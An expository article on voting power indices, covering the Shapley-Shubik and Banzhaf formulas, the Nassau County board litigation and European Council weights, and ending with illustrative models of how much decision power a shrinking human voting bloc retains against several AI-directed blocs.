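# Voting power indices and the gap between a share of resources and influence over decisions

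## Votes, quotas and two measures of voting power

A voting power index measures how often one voter's support decides the outcome of a vote. It depends only on how many votes each member holds and how many votes a proposal needs to pass. Lawyers and political scientists use these indices to assess councils, shareholder meetings and international organisations whose members hold unequal numbers of votes. In such bodies, a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to the member's influence over decisions.

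An example with three voters shows how poorly a share of the votes can reflect voting power. Suppose that A holds 50 votes, B holds 49 and C holds 1, and that a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. This is usually written [51; 50, 49, 1], with the quota first and the voters' weights after it. Brodie (2011), in *Power in Weighted Voting Systems*, calls this a "famous example". B has 49 times as many votes as C, yet B can do nothing that C cannot. Either can pass a proposal with A, but they cannot pass one without A because they have only 50 votes between them.

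The Shapley-Shubik index measures voting power by considering every possible order of the voters. In each order, votes are added one voter at a time, and the pivotal voter is the one whose votes first bring the total up to the quota. Three voters have six possible orders.

| Order | Running total of votes | Pivotal voter |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50, 99, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 50, 51, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, 99, 100 | A |
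| B, C, A | 49, 50, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 51, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 50, 100 | A |

A is pivotal in four orders out of six, B in one and C in one. Their Shapley-Shubik indices are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

The Banzhaf index depends on which voters are in a group, not the order in which they join. A coalition is any set of voters, and it wins if its combined votes meet the quota. A voter is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that voter.

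| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical voters |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

The coalition of all three still wins with 51 votes if B leaves and with 99 if C leaves, so only A is critical. In total, A is critical three times, and B and C once each. Dividing these counts by their sum, 5, gives Banzhaf indices of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The two methods give A different leads, but both give B and C equal power.

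If A keeps 50 votes and B transfers votes to C one at a time, no one's power changes as B's holding falls from 49 votes to 1. If B instead gives one of its 49 votes to A, the game becomes [51; 51, 48, 1]. A can then pass or block any proposal alone, and B's index falls to zero, even though B still has 48 per cent of the votes.

### Definitions and formulas

A weighted voting game consists of a list of voters' weights and a quota. The voters face a yes-or-no question, and the answer is yes if the weights of those in favour add up to at least the quota. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008), in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*, give the example [9; 8, 7, 2], where the quota is 9 and the weights are 8, 7 and 2. Any two voters can win together, so each has a third of the power, although the smallest holds under 12 per cent of the total weight.

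A dummy is a voter who has votes but can never change a result, like B after A reaches 51. Real voting bodies have had dummies, including the county board of Nassau County, New York, and the first Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community.

A veto is the ability to stop any proposal by withholding support. In [51; 50, 49, 1], A has a veto because B and C cannot win without A, but A cannot pass anything alone. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, credit the sociologist James Coleman with separating the ability to block proposals from the ability to pass them in 1971. Coleman's power to prevent action is the fraction of winning coalitions in which a voter is critical, which is 3/3 for A and 1/3 for B. His measure of the power to initiate action is the fraction of losing coalitions that a voter could turn into winning ones by joining. The game has five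 losing coalitions (counting the empty one). A could turn three of them into winning coalitions and B could turn one, so A scores 3/5 and B scores 1/5. A voter with a veto always scores 1 on prevention but may score very little on initiation.

A bloc is a group of votes that always go the same way, so it counts as one voter with their combined weight. The arithmetic is the same whether one person directs all the votes or their holders have agreed to vote together. Forming a bloc often adds power. In a council of 40 members with one vote each, deciding by simple majority, 11 members who vote separately have 11/40 of the Shapley-Shubik power between them. If they vote as a bloc while the other 29 stay separate, the bloc can stand in any of 30 places in the line and is pivotal in 11 of them, so its index is 11/30.

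Uniting can also reduce a group's power. Lecture notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology use the game [5; 3, 3, 1, 1, 1], where each small voter has a Shapley-Shubik index of 4/30 and the three together have 12/30, or 40 per cent. If they unite, the game becomes [5; 3, 3, 3] and their bloc has one third. The same merger lowers their normalised Banzhaf total from 3/7 to 1/3. To measure a group's power, one therefore has to know whether its members vote together and whether their opponents do, as well as how many votes the group has.

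The general formulas need a little notation. Let n be the number of voters and S any set of voters that does not include voter i. Write |S| for the number of voters in S, and let v(S) be 1 if S is a winning coalition and 0 if it is not. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is then 1 when voter i turns a losing set into a winning one, and 0 otherwise. Both indices add up this difference over every possible S:

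Shapley-Shubik index of i = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Banzhaf index of i = sum over all S of [ 1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹ ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to measure corporate and political control, describes the factor in the first formula as the probability that exactly the members of S come before voter i in a random order. In the second formula, 2ⁿ⁻¹ is the number of sets that the other voters can form.

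A turns three sets of voters into winners by joining them: B alone, C alone, and B with C. The Shapley-Shubik factor is 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6 for each single voter and 2! × 0! / 3! = 1/3 for the pair, so A's total is 2/3. The Banzhaf factor is 1/4 for every set, so A's total is 3/4.

That 3/4 differs from the 3/5 given earlier because the earlier figure was rescaled. By the formula, the three voters' Banzhaf indices are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which sum to 5/4. Dividing each index by this sum gives the normalised Banzhaf index, 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Shapley-Shubik indices always sum to 1, since every order has exactly one pivotal voter, whereas several voters can be critical to the same coalition. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to power indices for explaining the output of AI models, traces the difference to the fixed weight that the Banzhaf index puts on every coalition.

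It is easy to check every order of three voters by hand, but ten voters have 3,628,800 orders. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra studied the problem of deciding which of two games gives a particular voter more power, which arises whenever votes change hands. They proved that, for both indices, this problem is complete for a class called PP, which contains all the problems in the better-known class NP. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every such game. This matters less in practice because standard counting methods work well when weights are whole numbers of moderate size, and listing every case is enough for a body with a handful of blocs.

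### What each index assumes

The two indices grew out of different problems. Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, worked out the essentials of the Banzhaf index in 1946 with the newly founded United Nations in mind, but few people noticed. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik came to the subject from game theory. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), they offered their index as a way to detect biases that the designers of a legislature had neither suspected nor intended. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented Penrose's idea in 1965 while arguing against using weighted voting to achieve "one person, one vote". He mainly compared the number of cases in which each voter was decisive. According to Felsenthal and Machover, his followers introduced the normalised version.

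*InfluenceNet* (2025), a paper on neural networks that estimate both indices, contrasts Banzhaf, which treats all coalitions as equally likely, with Shapley-Shubik, which treats all orderings of voters as equally likely. The Banzhaf assumption amounts to every voter independently tossing a fair coin. With many voters of one vote each, coin tosses rarely produce a lopsided result, so most of the weight falls on coalitions that contain about half the voters. In a random ordering, a voter is as likely to come first or last as in the middle, so very small and very large coalitions carry as much total weight as medium-sized ones.

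If voters decide by coin toss, a voter's chance of ending up on the winning side is one half plus half the voter's Banzhaf index, as Penrose had already found. In [51; 50, 49, 1], this chance is 7/8 for A and 5/8 for B and for C. A dummy gets the result it wants exactly half the time, by luck, so being satisfied with a body's decisions is not evidence of having influenced them.

According to Felsenthal and Machover, the deeper difference between the two measures is the meaning of "power". Penrose and Banzhaf meant influence over whether a proposal passes. Shapley and Shubik's approach suits a different meaning, a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide. Often no such prize exists, because a new law or a declaration of war affects winners and losers alike.

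A committee of five members with one vote each shows why the choice of index matters. Under simple majority rule, each member's Shapley-Shubik index is 1/5 and Banzhaf index is 3/8. If the committee switches to unanimity, the Shapley-Shubik index is still 1/5, since the members remain equal and the total remains 1, but the Banzhaf index drops to 1/16. Every member has gained a veto, but the chance that a given member's vote decides the result is a sixth of what it was. The Banzhaf index before rescaling is therefore the better measure of whether a group has lost influence over decisions, as opposed to its place relative to others.

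Rescaling can reverse the direction of a change. Felsenthal and Machover compare [3; 1, 1, 1, 0] with [3; 1, 1, 1, 1], where the fourth member has received a vote. The first member's Banzhaf index rises from 1/4 to 3/8, because a proposal no longer needs all three of the original voters. The same member's normalised index falls from 1/3 to 1/4, because four voters now share the total. Anyone who looked only at the normalised index would mistake this gain in influence for a loss. That mistake is easy to make when newcomers are joining a body, which is the situation that worries people about AI.

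Neither picture describes how people vote. Members of parliaments follow parties, shareholders follow advisers, and neighbours often want the same thing. Penrose admitted this in 1952 but argued that no one can easily predict a representative's future decisions. Coleman separated the formal power that a constitution gives from the power seen in behaviour, and Banzhaf made much the same distinction. Both indices seem to be sound measures of formal power, which is what a rule makes possible before anyone knows the issues or the voters' opinions. They seem to be weak forecasts for a particular body whose members' leanings are already known. Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that the Shapley-Shubik index can also measure influence, but only under an assumption that, in Felsenthal and Machover's reading, makes voters behave in effect like clones.

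A voter's share of the votes is also sometimes a good guide to its power. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American constitutional convention of 1787, feared that the large states would have far too much power in the House of Representatives if each state's members voted as a bloc. Felsenthal and Machover analysed the resulting game, with 13 states, 65 votes and a quota of 33, and found each bloc's power almost exactly proportional to its votes. Martin was right that power can be out of proportion to votes, but he was wrong about the House. Penrose had sketched a general reason why the two can match. When a body has many voters, each small compared with the whole, and the quota is half the total, the ratio between two voters' Banzhaf indices tends to approach the ratio between their votes. His proof was faulty, but the result holds in a wide variety of cases.

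*Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* covers games in which small voters have one vote each and big voters have several. The ratio of the big voters' combined power to their combined share of the votes never exceeds a small constant under the Shapley-Shubik index, but it has no upper limit under the Banzhaf index. When there are a few big voters and many small ones, the choice of index can therefore affect the big voters' measured power as much as their votes do.

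### Why anyone tracks a human share

Current interest in human shares comes largely from a worry about AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of economies, states and cultures without any AI system seizing power. They argue that these institutions serve people fairly well today because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because the institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. If AI systems replace that labour, people lose their wages and the leverage of being needed. Losses in one domain then lead to losses in others, as when economic power is used to gain political influence. In a milder scenario, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people remain wealthy in absolute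 terms while AI systems control a growing share of resources and make a growing share of decisions.

What happened to B in the opening example suggests that people's influence over decisions could collapse well before their share nears zero, rather than falling in proportion to it. This claim needs testing. C's position suggests that a small share can instead carry disproportionate influence, since C had as much power with one vote in a hundred as B had with 49. Whether a human minority would be more like B or C depends on the quota and on how the remaining votes divide into blocs. It also depends on whether the matter is decided by a vote, and much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, such as markets and culture, is not.

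Hardly anyone has computed either index for a body in which people and AI systems both hold votes. The closest work is probably *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a RAND report whose summary proposes three measures of decisive coalitions but mentions neither index.

Other AI research uses the indices to divide credit among the parts of a machine. Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026), in *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, compute both indices for groups of image and data classifiers that vote on the right label, with ties broken at random. A coalition scores when it picks the correct answer, so a classifier that votes for the wrong label can receive a negative value. This can't happen in a weighted voting game, where an extra supporter never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. The values are useful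 for deciding which models to drop from the group, but they don't measure how much say people keep, because all the voters are models.

Figures for a human bloc facing AI blocs are therefore illustrations, because someone has to choose the weights, the quota and which votes move together. The last choice deserves the most suspicion. Under majority rule with 100 votes, 51 AI-directed votes that always go the same way decide every outcome, but if they sometimes split, the other 49 may still decide a great deal.

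## Nassau County and the early European Council: votes without power

Nassau County is on Long Island, just east of New York City. Until the mid-1990s its legislature was a Board of Supervisors, on which supervisors from more populous places cast more votes. The town of Hempstead, with more than half of the county's people, sent two supervisors, and Oyster Bay, North Hempstead, Long Beach and Glen Cove sent one each. Mathematics textbooks usually give the 1964 board as [58; 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2], with 115 votes in total.

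The three largest members were the two Hempstead supervisors, with 31 votes each, and Oyster Bay, with 28. Any two of them could pass a proposal, since the smallest pair, 31 and 28, had 59 votes. None of the three could pass one with only the smaller members' support, because 31 votes plus the smaller members' 25 make 56. North Hempstead, Long Beach and Glen Cove were therefore dummies, although together they had 22 per cent of the votes. North Hempstead had three-quarters as many votes as Oyster Bay, but its 21 votes gave it no more power than Glen Cove's two. A human bloc with a fifth of the votes could find itself in the same position among larger AI blocs.

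In his 1965 article *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*, Banzhaf argued that a plan that seems to distribute power by population can leave small towns unable to affect any decision. According to Macmillan's *Suggested Readings*, a textbook reading list, he used the index to show that Nassau's system was unfair.

### A doubt about the quota

The quota of 58 does not fit the court records. In *Franklin v. Mandeville*, a ruling of New York's highest court, Gibson (1970) put Hempstead's votes at 49.6 per cent of the board's total. But 62 votes out of 115 are 53.9 per cent, enough for the two Hempstead supervisors to pass anything together. Gibson also quoted a clause in the county charter that barred any town from casting more than half of the total.

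His figure does fit 62 votes out of 125. One explanation is that the charter's limit had barred Hempstead from casting ten of its votes, which still counted towards the total. A majority would then have been 63. The table gives the number of combinations, out of 32, in which each member is decisive.

| Member | Votes | Decisive in, quota 58 | Decisive in, quota 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead (first supervisor) | 31 | 16 | 15 |
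| Hempstead (second supervisor) | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Oyster Bay | 28 | 16 | 11 |
| North Hempstead | 21 | 0 | 7 |
| Long Beach | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Glen Cove | 2 | 0 | 3 |

With a quota of 63, Hempstead's two supervisors fall one vote short and need the support of any one of the other four members. The textbook example's arithmetic is correct, but the real board may have had no powerless members.

### New York's courts adopt the index

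Banzhaf's argument reached New York's highest court in 1967, in a case about two rural counties. Washington County, whose towns ranged from 426 to 11,012 people, wanted to give each town one vote for every 279 residents. In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, Chief Judge Fuld (1967) accepted Banzhaf's definition of voting power and made it the legal test. A legislator who represents 60 per cent of the people and casts 60 per cent of the votes has all the power under majority rule, so such a plan would be invalid. A plan would also be invalid if the representative of 5 per cent of the people could never cast a decisive vote. Ideally, each member's share of the power, as measured by the normalised index, would match the share of the population that the member represents.

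Fuld recognised that some legislators have more influence than others because of their wealth, expertise or reputation, and he saw nothing unconstitutional in that. The court would consider only the power that the rules gave each member in theory. He also required any county that wanted weighted votes to supply a computer analysis, while warning that the courts might sink into a "mathematical quagmire". Judge Breitel, who dissented, would have required a plan's opponents to prove it unfair.

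Nassau first lost three years later, when Gibson's court ruled against the county because Hempstead had 57 per cent of the people but was barred from casting a majority of the votes, not because the small towns lacked power. The county then hired a computer analyst, who reviewed more than 2,000 combinations of votes and quotas, according to *Franklin v. Krause*, the 1973 decision on the resulting plan. The board chose [71; 35, 35, 32, 23, 3, 2], with 130 votes in total. Hempstead was again one vote short of passing a proposal alone, but the court approved the plan because it was satisfied that no municipality's share of the power differed from its share of the population by more than four percentage points.

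The new plan has the same winning coalitions as [63; 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2]. If the old majority really was 63, the computer search gave the board the same distribution of power it had before.

After the 1980 census the county changed the votes again, to [65; 30, 28, 22, 15, 7, 6]. Neaher (1984) set out the official figures for this plan in *League of Women Voters v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors*, when a federal appeals court upheld it. The last column below is a new calculation that treats Hempstead's two supervisors as a bloc with 58 votes.

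| Municipality | Population, % | Votes, % | Official share of power, % | Share of power if Hempstead votes as a bloc, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead | 55.9 | 53.7 | 53.8 | 70 |
| Oyster Bay | 23.1 | 20.4 | 21.2 | 10 |
| North Hempstead | 16.5 | 13.9 | 17.3 | 10 |
| Long Beach | 2.6 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 10 |
| Glen Cove | 1.9 | 5.6 | 1.9 | 0 |

Glen Cove's official share of power matches its share of the population almost exactly. That power comes from a single combination of votes, in which one Hempstead supervisor, Oyster Bay and Long Beach are in favour and the other Hempstead supervisor is against. If Hempstead's supervisors always agree, that combination never occurs and Glen Cove is a dummy. Oyster Bay, North Hempstead and Long Beach then have equal power, because Hempstead needs only one of them to win and they cannot win without Hempstead.

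### The judges' objection

The US Supreme Court never shared New York's confidence in the index. *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (Spatt, 1993), the federal ruling that ended Nassau's system, traces the Court's doubts through two cases. In one of them, *Whitcomb v. Chavis* (1971), about Indiana's legislature, the Court called Banzhaf's approach theoretical because the calculation left out party, race, past voting and everything else that affects how much a vote counts in practice.

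*Board of Estimate v. Morris* (1989) concerned a New York City board on which each of the five boroughs had one vote, although Brooklyn had six times as many people as Staten Island. Three citywide officials had two votes each. The city used the Banzhaf index to defend this arrangement, arguing that the court should measure the power of each borough's voters to affect the board's decisions. The justices unanimously refused. They held that working out whether districts have equal power in practice would be "a difficult and ever-changing task", and that a formula that leaves out a board's daily work cannot do it. They preferred to compare the number of people each representative serves.

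Eight residents of Nassau County relied on *Morris* when they challenged the 1982 plan. They pointed out that Hempstead's two supervisors belonged to the same party and nearly always voted together, whereas the index assumes that members vote independently. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* examines the statistical side of this objection. The residents' expert, the political scientist Steven Abrams, found that power was out of proportion to votes even as the index measured it. Long Beach had one more vote than Glen Cove but three times the power. When the board needed a two-thirds majority, which the plan set at 72 votes, Oyster Bay had 22 votes and North Hempstead had 15, but their power was identical.

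The board replied that supervisors' actual voting patterns had no bearing on whether the law had given them the right number of votes. Fuld had taken the same view in 1967. There is a good case for it, because supervisors and party alliances change while the rule stays in place, and a town with no power under the rule cannot gain any by electing a better supervisor. A court that judged the rule by how members voted would also have to judge it again after every election.

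Spatt sided with the residents. He held that *Morris* had rejected weighted voting of this kind, and added that most of the people governed by the system could not understand it. He also saw that Hempstead's size made any quota a problem. With a simple majority, Hempstead could decide every vote, and with a higher quota, Hempstead could pass nothing without votes from elsewhere, even though most of the county's people lived there. Banzhaf had written to the court in 1991 that the county had misapplied his index, that the plan was unconstitutional in any case, and that the residents had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons.

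The objection is strongest where members have a lasting reason to vote together, as Hempstead's supervisors did. In such cases the index should be calculated with those members as a bloc, which makes the case against Nassau's plan much stronger than it is on the official figures. Spatt instead divided the county's population by six supervisors and measured how far each municipality was from the average, which gave a maximum deviation of 156 per cent. This test has a larger flaw than the index because it ignores the weights, treating Glen Cove's six votes and the 30 of Hempstead's presiding supervisor as equal.

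Nassau replaced the board with a 19-district legislature, which first met in 1996. Weighted voting survived elsewhere in the state. *Redistricting and Weighted Voting Systems*, a set of slides from the New York State Association of Counties, describes a board in Columbia County with 23 members and 3,535 votes. The slides still cite Fuld's ruling to explain why a county should adjust its weights to equalise power.

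### Luxembourg and the paradox of new members

National ministers voted on the European Economic Community's laws in its Council, which began in 1958 with six members and the rule [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1]. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. The allocation looked generous to Luxembourg, because West Germany had more than 150 times its population but only four times its votes.

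Luxembourg had 5.9 per cent of the votes, but its vote could decide a result only if the other members in favour had exactly 11 votes. Every other member had an even number of votes, so this could never happen and Luxembourg had no power.

This was true only of decisions on proposals from the European Commission, the Community's executive. On other matters, the 12 votes had to come from at least four countries, so the three large members needed a fourth, which could be Luxembourg. Many important decisions required unanimity, which gave Luxembourg a veto. A country can therefore be a dummy under one of a body's voting rules but not under another.

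Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, and the Council adopted new weights: [41; 10, 10, 10, 10, 5, 5, 3, 3, 2]. Luxembourg had two votes out of 58. When Greece joined in 1981 with five votes, the quota rose from 41 to 45, but the other members' votes stayed the same. The table shows Luxembourg's position after each enlargement, for decisions on the Commission's proposals.

| Year | Luxembourg's share of votes | Banzhaf index | Normalised Banzhaf index |
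|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 1/17 (5.9%) | 0 | 0 |
| 1973 | 2/58 (3.4%) | 5/256 (2.0%) | 1.6% |
| 1981 | 2/63 (3.2%) | 26/512 (5.1%) | 4.1% |

Luxembourg's power rose both times its share of the votes fell. The political scientists Steven Brams and Paul Affuso named this effect the paradox of new members in 1976. Adding voters to a body can increase an existing voter's power even though that voter's share of the total shrinks.

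Luxembourg gained power in 1973 because the new quota was one vote above a total that the larger countries could reach in several ways. Its two votes were decisive when the other members in favour had 39 or 40. The four members with ten votes each make 40, and so do any three of them together with Belgium and the Netherlands, which can happen in four ways. Luxembourg was therefore decisive in five of the 256 possible combinations of the other members. It gained this power even though its votes had shrunk relative to those of its old partners, from a quarter of France's to a fifth.

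The 1973 figures mix the effect of new members with the effect of new weights, so 1981 is a clearer example. Luxembourg was decisive when the other countries in favour had 43 or 44 votes. With Greece now a member, the countries with ten or five votes could reach 40 in 13 ways, and adding either Denmark or Ireland brought the total to 43. That gives 26 decisive combinations out of 512. Luxembourg, with two votes, now had as much power as Denmark or Ireland, with three each, and its share of the power was larger than its share of the votes.

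France, however, lost power as new members joined. Its Banzhaf index fell from 31 per cent in 1958 to 21 per cent in 1973 and just under 20 per cent in 1981.

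## A human bloc facing a few AI blocs

In a simple model of a human bloc whose share of the votes shrinks while the rules stay the same, people hold a share h of the votes and always vote together. AI systems direct the remaining votes in k equal blocs, each with a share of (1 − h)/k. A proposal passes if it gets more than half of all votes. The calculations below are illustrative and treat the AI blocs as independent of one another. If people voted separately, their combined power could be higher or lower.

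### Three AI blocs

With three AI blocs, a random order is equally likely to put zero, one, two or three of them ahead of the human bloc. The human Shapley-Shubik index is therefore the number of these four positions in which the human bloc is pivotal, divided by four. The table gives the running total of votes just before and just after the human bloc joins. Each AI bloc has 20 per cent of the votes when people have 40 per cent, and 25.3 per cent when people have 24 per cent.

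| AI blocs ahead | Human share 40% | Human share 24% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 40 | 0 to 24 |
| 1 | 20 to 60 (pivotal) | 25.3 to 49.3 |
| 2 | 40 to 80 (pivotal) | 50.7 to 74.7 |
| 3 | 60 to 100 | 76 to 100 |

With 40 per cent of the votes, the human bloc is pivotal in two positions out of four, so its index is 1/2. With 24 per cent, it is never pivotal, because the human bloc and one AI bloc together fall just short of a majority, while two AI blocs have a majority without it.

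The same reasoning gives the exact thresholds:

- With no AI bloc ahead, the human bloc is pivotal if h is more than 1/2.
- With one ahead, the two blocs together need a majority, so (1 − h)/3 + h must be more than 1/2. This is true if h is more than 1/4.
- With two ahead, those two must not have a majority already, so 2(1 − h)/3 must be at most 1/2. This is true if h is at least 1/4.
- With three ahead, all the AI votes together must be at most half, so h must be at least 1/2.

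The human index is therefore 1 above one half, 1/2 between one quarter and one half, and 0 below one quarter. (At exactly one half it is 3/4, and at exactly one quarter it is 1/4.)

People lose no power in this model when their share falls from 49 to 26 per cent, but they lose all of it when their share falls further to 24 per cent. At 26 per cent, people need only one AI bloc to pass a proposal, whereas the AI blocs can pass one without people only if all three agree. At 24 per cent, any two AI blocs can pass a proposal. Each AI bloc's index doubles from 1/6 to 1/3 when the human share falls below one quarter.

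### Other numbers of AI blocs

The next table gives the human Shapley-Shubik index for one to five AI blocs.

| Human share | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 24% | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The column for k = 1 also covers any number of AI blocs that always vote together. In that case people have no power if their share is below one half, so their power depends heavily on whether the AI blocs would ally.

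In the other columns, people's power can be well above or well below their share of the votes. With 30 per cent of the votes, they have half the power against three AI blocs but only a fifth against four. With 10 per cent, they have a third of the power against two AI blocs and none against three.

A general rule explains the pattern. The human bloc is pivotal when neither the AI blocs ahead of it nor those behind it have a majority by themselves. Let m be the largest number of AI blocs that can combine without having a majority. The number of AI blocs ahead can then be anything from k − m to m, which makes 2m − k + 1 positions out of k + 1:

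Human Shapley-Shubik index = (2m − k + 1) / (k + 1)

(This leaves aside shares at which some set of AI blocs has exactly half the votes.) As the human share grows, each AI bloc shrinks and m rises one step at a time. A group of m AI blocs loses its majority when h passes 1 − k/(2m). With five AI blocs, this happens at h = 1/6, 3/8 and 1/2. The human index starts at 0 and rises to 1/3, 2/3 and 1 at those points.

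If k is odd, the smallest group of AI blocs that outnumbers the rest has (k + 1)/2 members. That group has a majority of the votes whenever h is below 1/(k + 1), so the human bloc is a dummy. The human bloc is smaller than each AI bloc exactly when h is below this same threshold. If k is even, the human bloc keeps an index of at least 1/(k + 1) at any share above zero.

The Banzhaf index has the same thresholds, but its values are often higher. *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games* (Aziz and Paterson, 2008) gives exact counts for one voter facing any number of equal voters. Against three AI blocs, a human bloc with between a quarter and a half of the votes is critical when one or two of them vote in favour. Each case can occur in three ways, out of eight combinations of AI votes, so the human Banzhaf index is 6/8, or 3/4. Against five AI blocs, it is 15/16 at a 40 per cent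 share and 5/8 at 30 or 24 per cent. A human bloc with 40 per cent of the votes would therefore decide nearly every result against five AI blocs, if they really did vote like independent coin tosses.

The printed formula for the equal voters mistakenly gives each of the three AI blocs three combinations in which it is critical, but the correct number is two.

### Breaking ties with a tiny share

People keep some power against an even number of AI blocs because the AI blocs can split equally, and then even a single human vote decides the result. Jelnov and Tauman (2013), in *Voting Power and Proportional Representation of Voters*, describe a parliament with an even number of equal-sized parties and one more party with a single seat. The single-seat party has as much power as any other, however many seats the others have.

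The US vice president has a similar role in the Senate. The Wilson Center's *Vice President's Role in Senate Is Occasionally Critical* quotes the constitutional rule that the vice president has no vote unless the senators are "equally divided". But *Power Index Rankings in Bicameral Legislatures and the US Legislative System* (2017) finds that both indices rank the vice president above a member of the House of Representatives, who can vote on every bill.

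A tie-breaker's power is easy to overstate, because ties are rare when one side has a comfortable majority. If 96 senators voted by tossing coins, about 8 per cent of their votes would end in a tie. But John Nance Garner cast only three tie-breaking votes in eight years as vice president, when, according to the Wilson Center, the Democrats never held fewer than 59 of the 96 seats.

The AI blocs also have to be close in size. Whatever their number, the human bloc decides the result only when the AI votes for and against a proposal differ by less than the human share. (If the difference exactly equals the human share, people can block a proposal that most AI votes support, but can't pass one that most oppose.) With two AI blocs on opposite sides, the gap between them must be smaller than the human bloc. If people had only 1 per cent of the votes, they would have a third of the power when the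 AI blocs had 49.6 and 49.4 per cent, but none when the AI blocs had 50.1 and 48.9 per cent.

### Unequal AI blocs

Equal AI blocs are a special case, and making them slightly unequal can change the human bloc's voting power at larger human shares too. In the table, the human bloc has 24 or 30 of the 100 votes, and three AI blocs split the rest in different ways. A proposal still needs more than 50 votes to pass.

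| Human votes | AI blocs' votes | Human Shapley-Shubik index |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 25⅓, 25⅓, 25⅓ | 0 |
| 24 | 26, 25, 25 | 1/12 |
| 24 | 46, 15, 15 | 1/6 |
| 24 | 34, 27, 15 | 1/3 |
| 30 | 24, 23, 23 | 1/2 |
| 30 | 35, 25, 10 | 1/3 |
| 30 | 45, 15, 10 | 1/6 |
| 30 | 51, 10, 9 | 0 |

When the AI blocs have 34, 27 and 15 votes and people have 24, any two of the three largest blocs have a majority. People therefore have a third of the power, and the smallest AI bloc is now the dummy. When the AI blocs have 45, 15 and 10 votes and people have 30, the largest bloc can win with any one partner. The other three can win without it only if they all vote together, so people have no more power than the AI bloc with 10 votes.

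Rounding alone can matter. AI blocs of 26, 25 and 25 votes are almost equal, but the two smaller ones together have exactly half the votes and need one more bloc to win. The human bloc is pivotal if it joins right after those two, which happens in one out of twelve possible orders of joining.

The index moves in jumps because four blocs can combine in only a few ways. If no combination holds exactly half the votes, majority rule allows only three patterns: one bloc has all the power, three blocs have a third each and the fourth is a dummy with none, or one bloc has half and the other three have a sixth each. The human bloc's index must therefore be 0, 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 or 1, whatever the shares.

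*Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues, 2019) counts 14 different games for four voters when the quota can be anything above one half. There are 62 for five voters and 11,971 for seven. With more blocs, power can take many more values, but it still changes only when some coalition crosses the quota.

### Uncertain sizes turn the steps into a slope

Nobody designing a voting rule today could know how large future AI blocs would be. One way to represent this uncertainty is to fix the human share and treat every division of the remaining votes among k AI blocs as equally likely. Jelnov and Tauman worked out the expected Shapley-Shubik index of a party in this position. For a human share below one half, with at least two AI blocs and a simple majority, their result becomes:

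Expected human index = [(k − 1) / (k + 1)] × [h / (1 − h)]

The formula follows from treating the AI votes as a line of length 1 − h, cut at k − 1 random points into k blocs. The cuts mark the running total as the AI blocs join one by one. The human bloc is pivotal if it joins when the total is between 1/2 − h and 1/2, a stretch of length h that contains (k − 1) × h/(1 − h) of the cuts on average. The human bloc is equally likely to join at the start, at any cut or at the end, which makes k + 1 possible moments. It cannot be pivotal at the start or the end, because its share is less than half, so the expected index is the average number of cuts in the stretch divided by k + 1.

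| Human share | 2 AI blocs | 3 AI blocs | 5 AI blocs | Very many AI blocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 24% | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Expected power now falls steadily as the human share falls, without the sudden loss at one quarter, but the jump at one half remains. Against three AI blocs, the expected index approaches 1/2 as the human share approaches one half, and it becomes 1 once people have a majority.

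A human bloc with less than half the votes has, on average, less power than its share of the votes when it faces two or three AI blocs. Against five AI blocs, its average power exceeds its share once that share is above a third, and against ten, once it is above 18 per cent. A human minority would therefore do better, on average, if the AI votes were split among many independent blocs.

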